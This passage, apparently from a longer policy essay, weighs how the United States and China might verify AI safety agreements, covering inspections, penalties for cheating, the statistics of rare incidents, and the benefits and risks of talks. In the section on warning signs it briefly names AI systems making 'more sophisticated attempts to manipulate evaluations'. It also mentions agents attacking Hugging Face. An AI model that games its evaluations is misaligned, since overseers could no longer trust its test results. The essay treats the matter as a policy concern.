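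Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain had resisted the necessary inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements covered only weapons that each side could watch from outside.

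The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't prove that fear of inspectors caused all that spending. Governments that dislike a limit can also claim that inspections would be dangerous. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) stresses that states pursue arms control for advantage as well as stability, so a state might refuse even harmless inspections if the limit would end its lead. Scott Bessent wants to preserve the American lead in AI, which suggests that this motive also matters.

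AI probably makes the dilemma worse, because AI models are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products. Coe and Vaynman expect the dilemma to be most severe for things with these features, and they note that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons. Many data centres are privately owned, which helps because inspectors would see fewer state secrets there than on a military base. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, so that they can admit inspectors later.

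The neutral data centre is a technical attempt to avoid the dilemma. Engineers can write a program that erases the data it examines and keeps only its verdict, which is impossible with a human inspector. In the example, such a program might catch 60% of violations while revealing no more than inspectors who caught 40%. The inspected state would still need to be sure that the monitoring devices contained no hidden spying equipment.

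### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appear. Wagman, a Harvard fellow, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, and thinks the first AI safety pact should assume that the two countries will not trust each other. The signs could include AI doing a growing share of AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual growth in computing.

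Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance is the rational choice. This could work in the earlier example. If a cheating state lost 7 instead of 2 when exposed, cheating would be worth 3 − 10*q*, and the state would gain nothing from it once the chance of exposure reached 30%. That is below the 40% the state can safely allow, so an agreement would become possible without any extra inspection.

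No court could impose the penalty, however, so Washington and Beijing would each have to threaten something that hurt the other without hurting itself too much. Washington already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has less left to threaten.

Heavy penalties also make false alarms more dangerous. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a violation but never reports one that didn't happen. AI tests are less reliable, as the allied institutes found when faults in their simulated computers affected the results. If an honest state had a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have a 40% chance of at least one within ten years.

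Most of Wagman's warning signs also appear first inside a laboratory. Satellites may show a large new data centre, but they would not show that AI has taken over more of the research there. A pact of this kind would therefore need evaluators that both governments accept, but no Chinese organisation takes part in the evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are more pessimistic. Gladstone AI, the company they founded, produced an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. They interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a US-China AI treaty won't happen on the current course. On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect an AI accident with many deaths to push Trump and Xi into direct negotiations instead. Washington would then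 have to confirm that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris said that "we do not have the verification technology" to do so with confidence.

The brothers want Washington to prepare tools for enforcing a deal, so they have some reason to emphasise what is missing. But Harack and colleagues also found in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres. Together, the two accounts suggest that if the tools take one to three years to develop and governments wait for a disaster before starting, leaders will have to negotiate without them. The Senate is a smaller obstacle, since the 1963 hotline and the 1972 naval agreement did not need its approval.

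### Counting rare incidents

Even if both governments can prove they kept a promise, they would need to know how many incidents would have happened without it to tell whether it lowered risk. In an invented example, serious AI incidents used to cause trouble between the two countries six times a year, and everyone knows this rate exactly. A new measure halves the rate, and three incidents happen in the first year.

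A count that low could also be luck. If incidents occur independently at an average of six a year, the number in one year follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* incidents is *e*⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ ÷ *k*!. Adding the probabilities for zero, one, two and three gives *e*⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 18 + 36), or about 0.15. So even a measure that had no effect would be followed by a year with three or fewer incidents about 15% of the time.

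| Usual rate | Years observed | Expected with no effect | Expected if the rate halves | Chance of a count this low with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a year | 1 | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| 6 a year | 2 | 12 | 6 | 4.6% |
| 1 a year | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4.6% |

After two years with six incidents instead of the expected twelve, luck is a less plausible explanation for the drop. If the expected rate were one incident a year, collecting the same evidence would take twelve years, and both the technology and the leaders would have changed by then.

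Even these figures are too optimistic. A measure that halved the rate would produce six or fewer incidents in two years only about 61% of the time, so a good measure could easily look disappointing. The usual rate would also be uncertain in practice. If the governments knew it only from twelve incidents in the previous two years, a fall to six would be much less convincing. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, 12 or more of the 18 incidents would fall in the earlier period about 12% of the time.

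AI incidents are also unlikely to be independent. One badly designed agent can cause a series of them, and hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Counts will therefore vary more than the formula predicts, and a quiet year is weaker evidence than the table indicates. The number of agents in use is also growing. If it doubled while each agent became half as likely to cause an incident, the count would not change.

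A successful incident channel could even make the figures look worse. Suppose twelve serious incidents happen every year but the two governments hear about only six. If the channel halves the true number and reveals all the remaining incidents, the governments would again count six and might conclude that it had achieved nothing. To avoid this mistake, they could keep a separate count of incidents they would have detected without notice from the other side.

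The governments most fear an AI accident that leads to fighting, and there is no past rate of such accidents to compare with. If one happened every ten years on average, there would still be a 37% chance of a decade without one. If a measure halved that rate, the chance would be 61%. So after a decade without such an accident, someone who began with even odds that the measure would halve the rate or have no effect would be only about 62% confident that it had worked.

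Governments can learn faster from more frequent events, such as near misses, or from how long it takes to explain an intrusion. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. If later notices regularly arrived within a day, officials would know within months that notification had improved. To conclude that risk had fallen, they would still have to assume that earlier notice makes leaders less likely to misjudge an accident, which is reasonable but not certain.

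Exercises could test that assumption. Suppose 40 teams of former officials play through the same imagined intrusion, and half of them, chosen at random, can use an incident channel. Ten of the 20 teams without the channel retaliate, and four of the 20 with it do. If the channel had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would still occur about 5% of the time. The evidence would be roughly as strong as two years of incident counts, and researchers could collect it in a few weeks. But players who know the intrusion isn't real may be calmer, or more reckless, than a president facing a real one.

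### What talks might achieve without checks

Most of what the United States and China have agreed about AI is too vague or too recent for any of these tests. Talks could still lower risk indirectly, by making officials familiar with each other, giving them a shared vocabulary or preparing later agreements.

Familiarity has the best historical support, which comes from the yearly meetings of US and Soviet admirals. But the admirals also had rules to apply and photographs to discuss, so it is hard to say how much knowing each other contributed. Several Americans have tried to build similar contacts on AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip they made to China to discuss how people could lose control of AI, about two weeks before the May summit. Like other track 2 participants, they did not speak for their government. Before the September meeting, the Center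 for American Progress urged officials to share their concerns about losing control of AI, but warned that nobody should expect a treaty.

A useful contact is someone who will be on duty in a crisis and has authority to speak. The governments could check whether a dialogue has produced such contacts by publishing, or at least exchanging, lists of who attended each meeting and which posts they held a year later.

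A shared vocabulary would be easier to measure. Before the talks, each side could separately read 20 short accounts of AI accidents and mark which ones it would report, then repeat the test a year later. If both sides decided by coin toss, they would agree on about ten cases, so a rise from 11 to 18 would be real progress. No public test of this kind exists for the US-China dialogue. The quarrel over the name "super intelligence" suggests that the two sides do not yet fully share a vocabulary.

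Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that China and the United States both need bodies that can use the same terms, define risk thresholds and evaluate what models can do. It finds that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and that the American process is voluntary and contested. If so, a glossary might have no official user in either country.

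The evidence on later agreements is mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months, the two countries had agreed on the hotline and a limited nuclear test ban. On this view, fear led to the agreements, rather than the years of talks before the crisis.

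But negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they already knew where they disagreed. The ban they signed in 1963 left out underground explosions, where they could not agree on inspections. Earlier talks may help governments act quickly once a crisis makes them willing, though we can't tell from this history whether they would have acted as quickly without those talks. The Biden-era talks on AI offer only limited support for the idea, since they produced the Peru statement on nuclear weapons but then lapsed until 2026.

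Some people see the agreements that can follow a dialogue as a danger. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks that identify shared concerns and set up crisis channels, but warns against drifting towards enforceable limits that would let other countries catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. Coe and Vaynman found that limits on warships were the most successful attempt at arms control in the period that produced the naval treaty, so the same history can also be used to argue for talks.

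Talks without checks could also do harm, most obviously by giving false comfort. The Soviet biological declarations are the clearest precedent. There is little sign so far that AI talks have made Washington complacent about China, since it tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A more likely danger is that politicians will treat the incident channel as finished once they have announced it, and will put off the domestic reporting rules it depends on.

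A government could also use talks as cover while it sped up its own AI development. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies would obey the rules and Chinese ones would not. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. These precedents show that states sometimes cheat, but they are not evidence of what Beijing intends with AI. Neither China nor the United States has accepted a limit on AI development, so the talks have also given Beijing almost nothing to cheat on. The talks would provide cover only if one country slowed down because it believed the other had, and neither government has said it is doing so.

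The last danger is that dialogues could leak technical knowledge, as Guest and colleagues warned. There is no well-documented case of a dialogue leaking an important technique, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a government that learned something valuable would keep quiet about it. A rival can also learn from American models through distillation, without attending a meeting, so ending the talks would remove only part of the danger.
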